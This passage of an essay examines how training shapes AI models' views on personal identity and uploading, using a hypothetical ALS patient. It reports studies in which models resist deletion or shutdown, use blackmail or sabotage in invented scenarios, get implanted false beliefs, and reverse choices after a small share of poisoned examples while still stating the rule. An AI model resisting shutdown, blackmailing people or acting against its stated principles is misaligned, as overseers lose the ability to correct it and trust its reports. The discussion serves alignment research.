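A poll about the teletransporter is especially easy to recognize as a test, because teletransporters don't exist. The models' votes for "it kills you" show how they answer when they can probably detect that someone wants their opinion. A better measure would be the advice a model gives during ordinary work, such as planning care for many patients, when a scan is one of the options and identity isn't mentioned.

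Researchers could estimate the q a model acts on by holding the patient's remaining time at six months and varying the number of years the scan offers until the model recommends it. If the model switches at ten years and is maximising expected years, then by the arithmetic at the start of this section it is acting as if q were 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%. Researchers could test whether it maximises expected years by asking the same model about a risky operation with the same payoff and a known chance of success. If it recommends the operation only when that chance is at least 20%, it is cautious about gambles in general, and its implied q for the scan is closer to 20%.

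A model in this test might say that scanning kills the patient and then recommend it. This could be the kind of inconsistency Järviniemi and colleagues found, but it could also be consistent. A model that is 95% sure the scan kills has reason to answer "yes, it kills" and, if it counts only expected years, to recommend the scan anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask for a probability instead of a verdict. They should also include patients who have refused the scan, since a model that respects refusals would not recommend it for them, however many years it might add.

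## Whether training can fix a model's answer

If a model told the ALS patient on Monday that she would survive the scan and on Tuesday that it would kill her, its developer would probably want to fix its answer. That could mean four things. Training might make the model give the same answer each time she asks the standard question. It might make the answer the same whether she asks about "waking up" or about "the copy". It might make the model keep its answer when somebody argues against it, for example by mentioning duplicates. Or it might make the model's choices match its answer, so that a model which says the scan would kill her also plans her care on that basis when nobody has mentioned identity.

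Most of what researchers know about these four comes from training models on other subjects, such as cake recipes and shipping, so it applies to personal identity only by analogy.

### Writing the view into a model's character

One method begins with written principles. AI companies keep the details of their versions private, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete version. The researchers write about ten first-person statements that describe a character. A statement about identity might be "I think a person lasts only as long as her brain does." A second model reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the statements. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the in-character answers. Finally, the model writes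 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on both.

They did this for 11 characters, including a loving one and a malicious one, on three small models. To test how deep the change went, they had the original model answer a question and then asked the trained model to continue with "Tell me more". A model that has changed only superficially tends to continue in the original model's voice. The three models scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 means a classifier recognised the intended character perfectly. When trained without the reflections and conversations, they scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

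Maiya and colleagues also tested which traits the models picked when they didn't have to explain themselves. They told each model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and adopt it without saying which it had chosen. Another model then judged which trait it had adopted. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving character, the average was 0.87, so the same few sentences had made the three models' personalities much more alike.

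This is good evidence that written principles can change a model's default behaviour. But the traits mostly concerned the model's manner, and a loving model could gently tell the patient either that she would survive or that she would not.

### Training on example answers

A developer could instead show the model many good replies to questions about scans, but a reply seldom reveals the reason behind it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport,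 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Replies to the patient would be ambiguous in the same way. "The emulation would not be you" fits three views: that she is an animal (animalism), that she is her brain, and that she survives through psychological continuity with the right kind of cause, which a scan is not. A model trained on that sentence could generalise to any of the three, and its advice about a preserved brain would depend on which one.

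Training examples work better when they include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from using blackmail or sabotage in invented workplace scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, reduced the rate just as much. So training a model to give reasoned advice can also change how the model itself acts in situations unlike the training conversations.

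Developers can train for consistency more directly. Clark, in *Import AI 434*, describes how Google DeepMind researchers took a model's own reply to a plain request, then trained the model to give the same reply when the request also contained flattery or a trick meant to get round its safety training. According to Clark, this made models less sycophantic without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. A developer could pair "Will I wake up after the scan?" with "Will the copy be me?" and train the model to give the same answer to both.

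But someone would first have to decide which wordings ask the same question. Training a model to treat "Can mind uploading be achieved?" and "Would I survive it?" alike would remove a distinction the patient needs. This training also starts from the answers the model already gives, so it would make a bad answer as stable as a good one.

### Training on invented documents

The third method is meant to change what a model treats as true. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, have a model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and reports set in that world, and train the target model to predict the text, much as it was originally trained.

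In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply training can implant false claims in a model. They usually implanted one claim at a time by training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, they also tried putting the claims in a prompt and editing the model's internal numbers directly.

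They said a model believed a claim deeply if it met three conditions:

- **It used the claim where nobody had mentioned it**, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **It kept the claim under pressure.** The researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
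- **Its internal activity resembled its response to true statements**, according to simple classifiers that the researchers had trained on general knowledge.

Direct editing mostly failed. Models with the claim in their prompt used it in tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Document training did well on both counts unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This kind of inconsistency would matter to the patient, since a model might apply a theory of identity in one task and reject it in another.

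A theory of personal identity doesn't contradict physics, so models might come to believe it as readily as they believed the more plausible claims. But models have already trained on several centuries of objections to such theories, which might make one harder to instill. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims and note that normative beliefs might be different. It is unclear whether a classifier that separates true from false general knowledge would reveal anything about a disputed philosophical view.

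The wording of the documents would matter too. Articles claiming that philosophers had *proved* that uploading kills would teach the model a falsehood, and it might then tell the patient that the dispute was over. Documents could instead describe the model as an assistant that thinks uploading probably kills, as Anthropic's documents describe the character it wants Claude to have. But Kutasov and colleagues found that after such training, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could therefore learn that a character with its name is an animalist and still answer differently when the patient asked for its own opinion.

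Training a new model for each claim is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one small model to treat anything in a labelled slot in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the slot, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the original model relied on the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. They also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found little trace of "false" or "wrong" while the model answered.

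If this worked for philosophical views, researchers could switch a model from animalism to the psychological view by changing one line. However, the model gave up these beliefs under push-back more easily than beliefs from documents about a single fact. The researchers also rewarded the model for not mentioning the slot. This raised its scores but, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, made them harder to trust, because the training had targeted what the scores measured.

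### When someone argues back

A patient who depends on a model for months will say a lot to it and will sometimes argue with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. In some tests two models debated moral dilemmas and safety requests, and in others one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. The researchers also tested the models' behavior with tasks in which each available tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

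| Model and activity | Stated view changed | Choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, persuasion | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4, reading about politics | 27.2% | 23.3% |

The researchers tested 2025 models on safety requests chosen because models disagreed on them, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models or to questions of identity. The two columns show that GPT-5 changed what it said more often than what it did, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. In the persuasion tests, stated views mostly changed in the early rounds, but choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Occasionally checking that a model still gave the patient the same answer would therefore be a poor way to find out whether its plans for her had changed.

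A developer should want a model to change its answer more readily in response to good arguments than bad ones. If the patient raised a good objection to animalism, for example, an animalist model ought to take it seriously. But this is hard to train for when philosophers disagree about which arguments are good. It would be easier to train models to resist pressure that contains no argument, such as repetition, flattery or an appeal to what other models said.

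### From the answer to the choice

Some experiments suggest that training on documents can change how a model acts. Li and colleagues put models in charge of a company's email, where the models learned that they might be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. The researchers trained the models first on documents explaining a set of principles they had written about self-preservation, then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs. They found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts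 tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a less hopeful result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, then trained both to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but not consistently in more realistic conversations and tasks.

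The two companies' results may be compatible. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions and included no safety training. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AIs making particular choices instead of explaining a set of principles. If later training mainly preserves what it exercises, a model's view about uploading could be lost, because hardly any ordinary task involves it.

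The most worrying evidence comes from a fictional shipping business. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a game in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. It can follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
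2. It then trained on 8,192 example choices in which the charter and the cheapest price always pointed to the same ship.

When the researchers later made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the second stage after changing 164 of the examples (2%) so that the assistant broke the charter to save money, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet its answers about the charter's rules were as accurate as before, and it was about as likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit.

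Medical examples would have the same weakness as the unaltered shipping examples. Even a million examples of good ordinary care would be consistent with both animalism and the psychological view. If a firm that sold scans then fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of its sales conversations, those conversations might determine how the model acted, even if it still said, when asked, that uploading kills. Baines and colleagues studied shipping decisions, not medical ones, and they caution that companies' private methods may work better than theirs. But their study is a clear case of a model's choices reversing while its stated view stayed the same.

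They also found that describing a rule is a weak substitute for demonstrating it. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. Training on the documents raised one model's rate of following those two rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. In a further experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

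### Telling a model what it is

The experiments closest to personal identity concern the model's own identity. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that an AI can coherently identify with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one conversation, a character, or a whole family of models. A system that identified with its weights might see their replacement as something like death, while one that identified with the model family might see it as more like growing older. Douglas and colleagues report that telling a model to adopt one of these identities can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

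In a follow-up, researchers assigned each of 13 models one of six such identities through its prompt and then offered it the others. The models rated their assigned identity highest 75% to 96% of the time, depending on the identity. A later extension tested identities that contained deliberate contradictions. In 36 of 48 set-ups, the models assigned these identities still gave them the highest average rating, largely because GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 favoured whatever they were given. A model's preference for an assigned view is therefore poor evidence that it has examined the view.

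Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, used training instead of prompts. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the current running process, the model family, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues explained what counts as the same self and when it ends, and the researchers removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They then trained five models on each answer and asked the 25 resulting versions to choose between options in invented scenarios.

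Each version became more protective of whatever it had learned to call itself. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did, and models trained to identify with the running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. Most versions also became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so resistance did not rise in general.

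The versions also disagreed about duplicates, as philosophers do. When asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was itself, the version that identified with its preferences said yes 83% of the time, and the version that identified with the running process never did. When a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy, the preference version approved 84% of the time and the process version 11%.

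This matters for the patient because the training contained only statements about identity and no examples of choices, yet the models' choices changed in the way the statements implied. However, Hao and Ho trained each version only once, from a single random starting point, and the models picked options in stated scenarios rather than taking real actions. The scenarios also asked about identity or described events that the training had covered quite directly, such as the end of a running process.

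Hao and Ho describe a related result by James Chua and colleagues (2026), who trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed new preferences about shutdown, deletion, memory, monitoring and their own autonomy. Training a model to make a single claim about its nature can evidently change attitudes that the training never mentioned.

All of this concerns what models say and choose about themselves. A model trained to think it survives in every copy might become more likely to tell the patient that she would survive in her copy, or it might treat humans as a different case. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the training also changes its view of human survival. Hao and Ho plan to release their versions, so researchers could easily test this by asking those versions about a human patient.

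### A test for a trained answer

Researchers could use three copies of one model to test whether training it on a view of human survival affects its choices. They would train the first copy on documents that support the psychological view and accept a scan as the right kind of cause, and the second on documents that support the view that a person is her brain. They would train the third on an equal amount of text that describes the dispute without taking sides. As in the self-concept study, the documents would contain no advice and no examples of anyone choosing a treatment.

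The researchers would then give each copy ordinary work, with tools for booking and buying, and never mention identity. For example, a copy might arrange brain preservation for a client who wants the best chance of coming back. It could choose a contract for chemical fixation or one for cold storage, and cold storage leaves more hope of repairing the original tissue. Because brain preservation already exists, a model is less likely to recognise the task as a test.

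| Task | Copy trained on the psychological view | Copy trained on the brain view |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a preservation contract | Fixation | Cold storage |
| Choose between a reliable destructive scan and six months of care | Scan | Care |
| Choose between a risky operation and six months of care | Same as the other copy | Same as the other copy |
| Treat a patient's pneumonia | Same as the other copy | Same as the other copy |

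The last two tasks are controls. Suppose the first copy booked the scan in 80% of runs and the second in 20%. If the first also chose an ordinary operation with the same risks and benefits in 75% of runs and the second in 70%, then 5 of the 60 points between them on the scan might reflect the first copy's greater willingness to take risks, and the other 55 or so might reflect the view of identity. The third copy would show whether both kinds of training had changed the model's choices or only one had. Researchers should also vary the prices and the order of the options, and include some clients who have refused a scan.

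Each copy would also answer direct questions in many wordings, and defend its answers against good arguments, bad arguments and mere insistence. Those results would show which of the other three things the training had fixed. If a copy gave the trained answer every time but still bought the same contract as the neutral copy, the training would have changed only its stated answer.

Finally, the researchers would fine-tune the copies again on several thousand examples of routine care, 2% of which would show an assistant acting on the opposite view. As in the shipping experiment, questions alone might not reveal a change, so the researchers would also need to repeat the purchasing and booking tasks.

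## Whether the question should be settled before deployment

Suppose a company is about to offer the ALS patient's AI adviser to every hospital in a country. Nobody has shown which theory of survival is right, and training can change what a system says about survival without changing what it does. The company could still pick a theory and train the system to hold it. It could instead train the system to follow each patient's own view, or limit the system to following instructions and taking steps that people can undo. The company could also try to make the system good enough at philosophy to handle the question itself.

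A company could combine these options, and there may be others. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, lists the ways AI could go well despite unsolved philosophy. One reader complained that lists of the "only" ways something can happen usually show a lack of imagination. Dai would rather pause AI development while people work on the philosophy.

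### Choosing an answer in advance

A system that arranges treatment will sometimes have to decide whether a scan that destroys a patient's brain saves the patient or kills them. If its developer hasn't settled the question, nobody will know how the system will answer it until the system acts. A doctor with a mistaken theory of personal identity can harm only her own patients, but a model used in every hospital would make the same mistake in all of them, and the destroyed brains couldn't be restored. A developer who chose a theory openly could at least publish it, let philosophers criticise it, and test whether the system acts on it.

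Dai gives another reason to deal with such questions early. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see it, and he expects them to hold a system back while a legible problem is unsolved. They may well release a system whose problems are "illegible" to them. Whether patients survive being scanned looks like an illegible problem, because their emulations would thank the hospital either way. Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, so a developer could do a lot of good just by publishing how its model behaves when a scan is one of the options.

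A company that chooses a theory of personal identity may choose the wrong one. If it trained the system to believe that people are their brains and the psychological view were true, the system would steer dying patients away from uploading, which could have saved them, for as long as hospitals used it. If the company made the opposite mistake, the system would steer patients toward uploading, which would kill them. Philosophers are divided about uploading, and no company has evidence that would justify overruling either side. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have "at best a second draft" and says it is obviously too early to make the description hard to amend. The same seems true of any theory of identity that a company might add.

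A company could instead decide what the system may do and leave the theory of identity open. For example, it could rule that the system must never arrange a destructive scan for someone who hasn't asked for one. Hospitals make similar rules when they stop using a drug before anyone is sure it is harmful. Such a rule still depends on the judgment that a mistaken killing is worse than a missed rescue. That judgment is harder to accept for an unconscious patient who will die tomorrow than for a healthy person with forty years left.

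### Following each person's own view

People already make medical decisions on religious and philosophical grounds. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion, and her doctors respect the refusal without sharing her theology. An AI system could similarly follow each patient's own view of whether she would survive a scan, helping one patient to book it and protecting another from it, so the company wouldn't have to impose a theory on anyone. If a practice-dependent view of identity is right, a patient's own plans may help to determine whether she survives.

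An AI system could follow a patient's choice about being scanned, or it could act as though her theory of survival were true for her. The two policies can give different results. Suppose technicians scan two unconscious brothers by mistake. One had always believed that people survive scanning, and the other that it kills them. A system that treated each brother's theory as true for him would report one survivor and one death, even though the scans were exactly alike. Following patients' choices avoids this absurdity, but it gives the system no guidance when, as here, nobody has made a choice.

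Most people have never said what they think about scanning or preservation. When a man is dying after a car crash, the system may have only minutes to recommend whether and how to preserve his brain. It could ask his relatives, predict his view from his emails, or assume he held the most common view. Organ donation raises a similar problem, since lawmakers have to decide whether to presume consent or refusal when people have said nothing. Keeping the tissue without scanning it leaves the most options open, but storage costs money that his family may need, and it is worth paying for only if he has some chance of coming back. So the company has to settle part of the question in advance for people who left no instructions.

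People also change their minds. Suppose the ALS patient refuses the scan in March because she thinks it would kill her. In April, after weeks of talking to the system about it, she asks for the scan. Her latest view should normally count, but here the system may have produced it. A sensible rule would let her refuse at any moment, but would grant a request for something irreversible only if she kept to it for a while and still wanted it after talking with someone other than the system. However, a 30-day wait would use up about a sixth of the six months she has left.

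Cases involving children are even harder. Suppose a six-year-old girl is dying and her parents believe that a scan would save her. Parents usually decide for their children, but a court may overrule them if they refuse a life-saving transfusion, because nobody in court doubts that it would keep the child alive. With a scan, the judge would have to decide whether the parents were rescuing their daughter or having her killed. Following people's own views was supposed to avoid that question. If the girl had years to live, the system could wait until she was old enough to choose. Otherwise, it could suggest preserving her brain after a natural death, which would not shorten her life.

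The strongest objection to this policy comes from a case in which a copy disagrees with her original. Suppose the ALS patient dies, leaving written instructions that say she is her brain and wants it kept until doctors can repair it. Years later, technicians make a rough emulation of her by a method that leaves the brain intact. The emulation remembers writing the instructions, but now that she has woken up, she is sure she survived. She asks the system to stop paying for storage and spend the money on better hardware for her.

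The system couldn't follow "the person's own view" without first knowing whether the emulation or the original is the person. It could let each decide only about her own body or hardware, so that the emulation could ask to be switched off but could not have the original's brain thrown away. That seems to me the best rule available, because it protects the patient whichever one she is. But it doesn't settle who owns the money, and someone sure that the emulation is the patient would see no reason to stop her from deciding what happens to her old brain.

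### Instructions and reversible steps

Perhaps the system needs no view of survival if it only does what people tell it and avoids steps they can't undo. People could then decide later, when they know more and have better AI to help them. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI?* makes a similar argument about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. It explains that solving metaethics before anyone built transformative AI had seemed highly important, until someone pointed out that people could tell an AI to do the same thinking if it was at least as good at metaethics as they were and did what they intended.

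Companies already build products like this, such as OpenAI's "dots", which are agents that run continuously and take on ongoing work for a user. OpenAI explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that users set the goals and decide what a dot may do by itself, that a separate check takes place before it acts, and that users make the important decisions.

An agent that avoids irreversible steps still has to know what counts as a loss, and that depends on which theory of identity is correct. Suppose the agent is tidying a hospital's computers and finds a dead woman's old brain scan, which nobody has opened for years. On animalism the scan is a record that can be deleted as a matter of routine, but on the psychological view it may be her only chance of coming back.

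For the ALS patient, no option is fully reversible:

| Step | What people can't do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary care, then cremation | Revive her or scan her brain |
| Cold storage | Recover any structure that the process destroyed |
| Chemical fixation | Repair the living tissue, unless someone learns to undo fixation |
| Destructive scan | Repair the original brain |
| Deletion of the scan data | Run an emulation from it |

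Preservation after a natural death rules out the fewest options, and it would give philosophers more time. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai guesses that solving metaphilosophy (understanding what philosophy is and how to do it well) may take at least several decades. If storage failed for 0.5% of preserved people each year, an invented figure, about 78% would still be preserved after fifty years and the other 22% would have been lost during the delay.

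Dai doubts that deferring to humans is safe. He expects AI to produce more arguments and counterarguments than anyone has time to read, so people will be tempted to let it draw the conclusions. Those who draw their own may still get them wrong. Dai therefore thinks it is "enormously risky" to go through the transition to advanced AI with systems that are not competent at philosophy, even if those systems let people correct them. His objection is strongest where people have to decide quickly and has less force against a policy of keeping brains in storage, because storing them and waiting depends less on good philosophy.

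### Carlsmith's argument for human-like philosophy

The case for building systems that can do the philosophy comes mainly from Carlsmith. He starts with how philosophers often study a concept that people already use, such as knowledge. They propose an analysis of the concept and test it on unusual cases. When the analysis conflicts with their intuitions, they revise one or the other until the two fit together as well as possible, a state called reflective equilibrium.

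Machine learning has a similar problem, because a model trained on one range of cases must later handle cases outside it. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to face this constantly, because they will have far more information and ability than any human who has tried to be honest or helpful, and will work in a world that AI has changed. Developers will want them to extend concepts like honesty and helpfulness in ways that people would accept.

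Carlsmith asks whether existing moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs, and suspects that people could extend those practices in several ways, none of them uniquely right. People might still care which way an AI chose, because they want it to reason by their own method, even though they couldn't say exactly what that method is. An AI could therefore reason carefully and still reach conclusions that no human would endorse, which is why Carlsmith asks for philosophy that is "human-like" as well as good.

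He also limits the claim by saying that developers don't have to solve philosophy first, or even know how they would solve it, as long as they take the next few steps well. An AI's concept of honesty has to withstand only as much pressure as that AI will put on it. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time and still get on with their lives. An AI that is unsure what people want can often "just ask us".

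Asking fails in three situations that Carlsmith describes:

- The case may be too complicated for any human to understand.
- There may be no time to ask, or no way to get an answer.
- The way the AI explains the question may determine the answer it gets.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A very capable AI could predict how someone would respond to every possible way of putting a question, so by choosing how to put it, the AI would also be choosing the answer. It would need its own sound judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He thinks that if AIs got this wrong everywhere, the result could be a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

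Most of this argument also applies to uploading, though Carlsmith doesn't make that connection. Asking mostly works with the ALS patient, who is awake, can type and has months to think. Asking would fail if her heart stopped before she had chosen between fixation and cold storage. It might also fail if engineers invented procedures that everyday language doesn't cover, such as running a thousand partial copies of her for an afternoon and merging what they learned. The system would also have to decide which wording was fair before it could ask her about a scan.

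Carlsmith suggests that the stakes often fall as a concept becomes harder to apply, but this fits the patient's case poorly. Someone who values life, for example, needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. Parfit could say something similar about the patient's survival. But she would lose six months by having the scan however people extended the concept, and if Swinburne is right, everything she cares about may depend on a case where nobody can tell how the concept applies.

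Carlsmith worries most about errors that people can't later correct. One mistaken scan would be a disaster for one family, but if a whole society moved into computers and scanning turned out to kill, nobody could bring the original people back.

Carlsmith wants developers to train models on examples of people doing philosophy well in the middle of a practical task, more than on academic papers. On the question of survival, an example might show an adviser who, while comparing preservation contracts for a family, notices that the contracts suit different views of what a person is and explains this before recommending one. Carlsmith would also let AIs reflect on their principles in controlled conditions and study what they conclude. Developers could start with AIs that don't go rogue and whose tasks need less exact agreement with human thinking, and use them to help with the harder cases.

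### What the critics say

In the longest reply under Carlsmith's essay, Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that the tools Carlsmith lists are good enough. Training on philosophy is slow because humans have to write or grade the examples, and there is no trustworthy answer to check them against. Human graders are unreliable when a superhuman system is trying to win their approval, and methods for helping people supervise stronger AIs have been underwhelming so far. An AI might also seem good at philosophy without having learned everything important about it. Fluency can hide such gaps, as it did with the models that predicted philosophers of biology would favour the *biological* view of identity.

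Dai worries mainly that by the time AIs are better than people at most things, it may be too late to stop if their philosophy is still poor or distorted. He later added that there might be a narrow way out if the AIs recognised that they were bad at philosophy and saw why that was dangerous. In other comments, he warns that AI could slow philosophy down by producing plausible bad arguments, or by persuading people that their own bad ideas are good.

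Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that AI could do philosophy quickly because philosophy needs no experiments. Superintelligent AIs could also help design more philosophically competent ones. And humans presumably know some philosophical truths by some means, which AI could plausibly imitate. Dai partly agrees about speed. He thinks philosophy could plausibly advance faster than science when scientists have to wait for laboratory results.

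Faster reasoning seems unlikely to settle the question of survival, because philosophers have had the main arguments for centuries and still disagree about which ones succeed. If an AI announced that animalism was true, people would have to judge its reasons, and speakers on a Forethought podcast ask whether anyone could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. They also warn that people may reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Developers who rejected weird conclusions when training models might have trained out Parfit's view that identity is not what matters.

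Dai's last objection to Carlsmith is about whose philosophy an AI should learn, since people disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. Dai finds it unacceptable for developers to impose their own tradition on everyone, or to have AI reproduce either the whole range of human views or some compromise between them. Another commenter pointed out that humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs. Carlsmith concedes that different people might reason differently even on reflection, and compares the problem to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow. But even an AI that imitated human philosophy perfectly would have to choose between Olson's, Parfit's and Swinburne's views of personal identity.

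The choice would matter less if people who reflected for long enough ended up agreeing. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, is fairly optimistic that they would. He argues that people have good strategic reasons to share the future with others, and deep instincts for fairness that could grow into wider care. But his questioner understood him to believe that Claude would almost certainly *not* end up in the same place. If so, letting an AI reflect by itself would not be a safe substitute for human reflection. Even if people agreed about how to treat one another, that would not settle whether a scan kills the person scanned.

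Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replies that it could be a mistake to make reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, though he acknowledges that Carlsmith says only that philosophers "typically" work this way. DiGiovanni is sympathetic to foundationalism, the view that some principles need no further support once people fully understand them, and that intuitions about cases mainly help people find those principles.

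Choosing a philosophical method may mean favouring some theories of identity over others, which could change what an AI concludes about survival. Most people feel that they would go with their cerebrum if it were transplanted. In reflective equilibrium, that feeling counts as some evidence against animalism. A foundationalist could give it little weight and look instead for the principle that is most plausible in itself, for example the principle that one thing can't become another because of events elsewhere.

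### Plans that rest on a disputed assumption

Dai has also challenged a plan that depends directly on emulation. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes to make AI safe by training it to imitate a particular human very closely. It suggests there is a decent chance that, for nearly everyone, only an emulation could be a perfectly faithful successor, because a person's values may be about as complicated as her whole mind.

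In the discussion that followed, Dai replied that this conclusion depends on a disputed view in metaethics. If there are facts about how to turn vague feelings into definite preferences, an AI that isn't an emulation could use them, while an emulation might not be able to find them or want to. He asked whether anyone should base a safety plan on that view when philosophers are so divided and unlikely to agree in time. The author answered that the plan would still work even if only some of the uploads sorted out their values.

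Dai then raised the problem of identity. Some people want *themselves* to become wiser or more powerful, and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy did. The author said that the aim was simply to keep everyone from dying, and Dai replied that even "not wanting to die" is very poorly defined. The author's best answer was that odd theories of immortality don't make him drive recklessly. That is a good reason to avoid obvious dangers before the philosophical questions are settled. It is less helpful when the proposed way to avoid death is uploading, because people then need to know whether they would survive it.

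Training may also make an AI worse at philosophy. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, an essay apparently also by Dai, argues that a competent philosopher today should be unsure about the nature of values, and so unsure whether serving human wishes is always right. Training that rewards an AI for being sure could suppress the reasoning that leads to doubt, or teach the AI to hide it. By the same logic, training a model to be a firm animalist might make it worse at noticing good objections to animalism. One commenter suggested using separate systems for philosophical research, planning on people's behalf, and simply following instructions. A hospital could then use a system that takes no view of its own, while researchers use another to study the hard questions.

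### What developers have published

Companies have released their models without settling any of this, and their published rules borrow from several of the options. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and warns that the model's behaviour might not always match it. Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that he helped to write the document, though he speaks there only for himself.

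According to Lawfare, the constitution's core values include people's wellbeing, autonomy and right to self-determination, and it calls for professional reticence on contested political and social questions. Lawfare's reviewer objects that these are the values of rich Western democracies, and that Anthropic mostly leaves Claude to weigh them against each other. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, suggests that the company leaves this to Claude deliberately. It wants Claude to be a wise agent that can make good decisions amid "moral uncertainty and disagreement", which is close to what Carlsmith hopes for.

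OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should also use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. This would help a system follow a patient's own view of survival, provided it didn't treat a joke about being uploaded as consent.

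Some of these values give little guidance about a scan. For OpenAI, minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. But two advisers could foresee the same events in the scanner and disagree about whether the patient would die. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and no profession has norms for emulations yet. Mowshowitz (2026) complains more broadly in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters.

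When a patient asks, "Will it be me?", it works well for a model to describe the dispute fairly and keep its opinion to itself. But if a client asks it to choose and pay for a preservation contract, it has to buy one or another. It should explain the difference and ask the client which they want whenever it can. When it can't, it has to act on some view of personal identity, even if it never states that view.

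### Where the positions part

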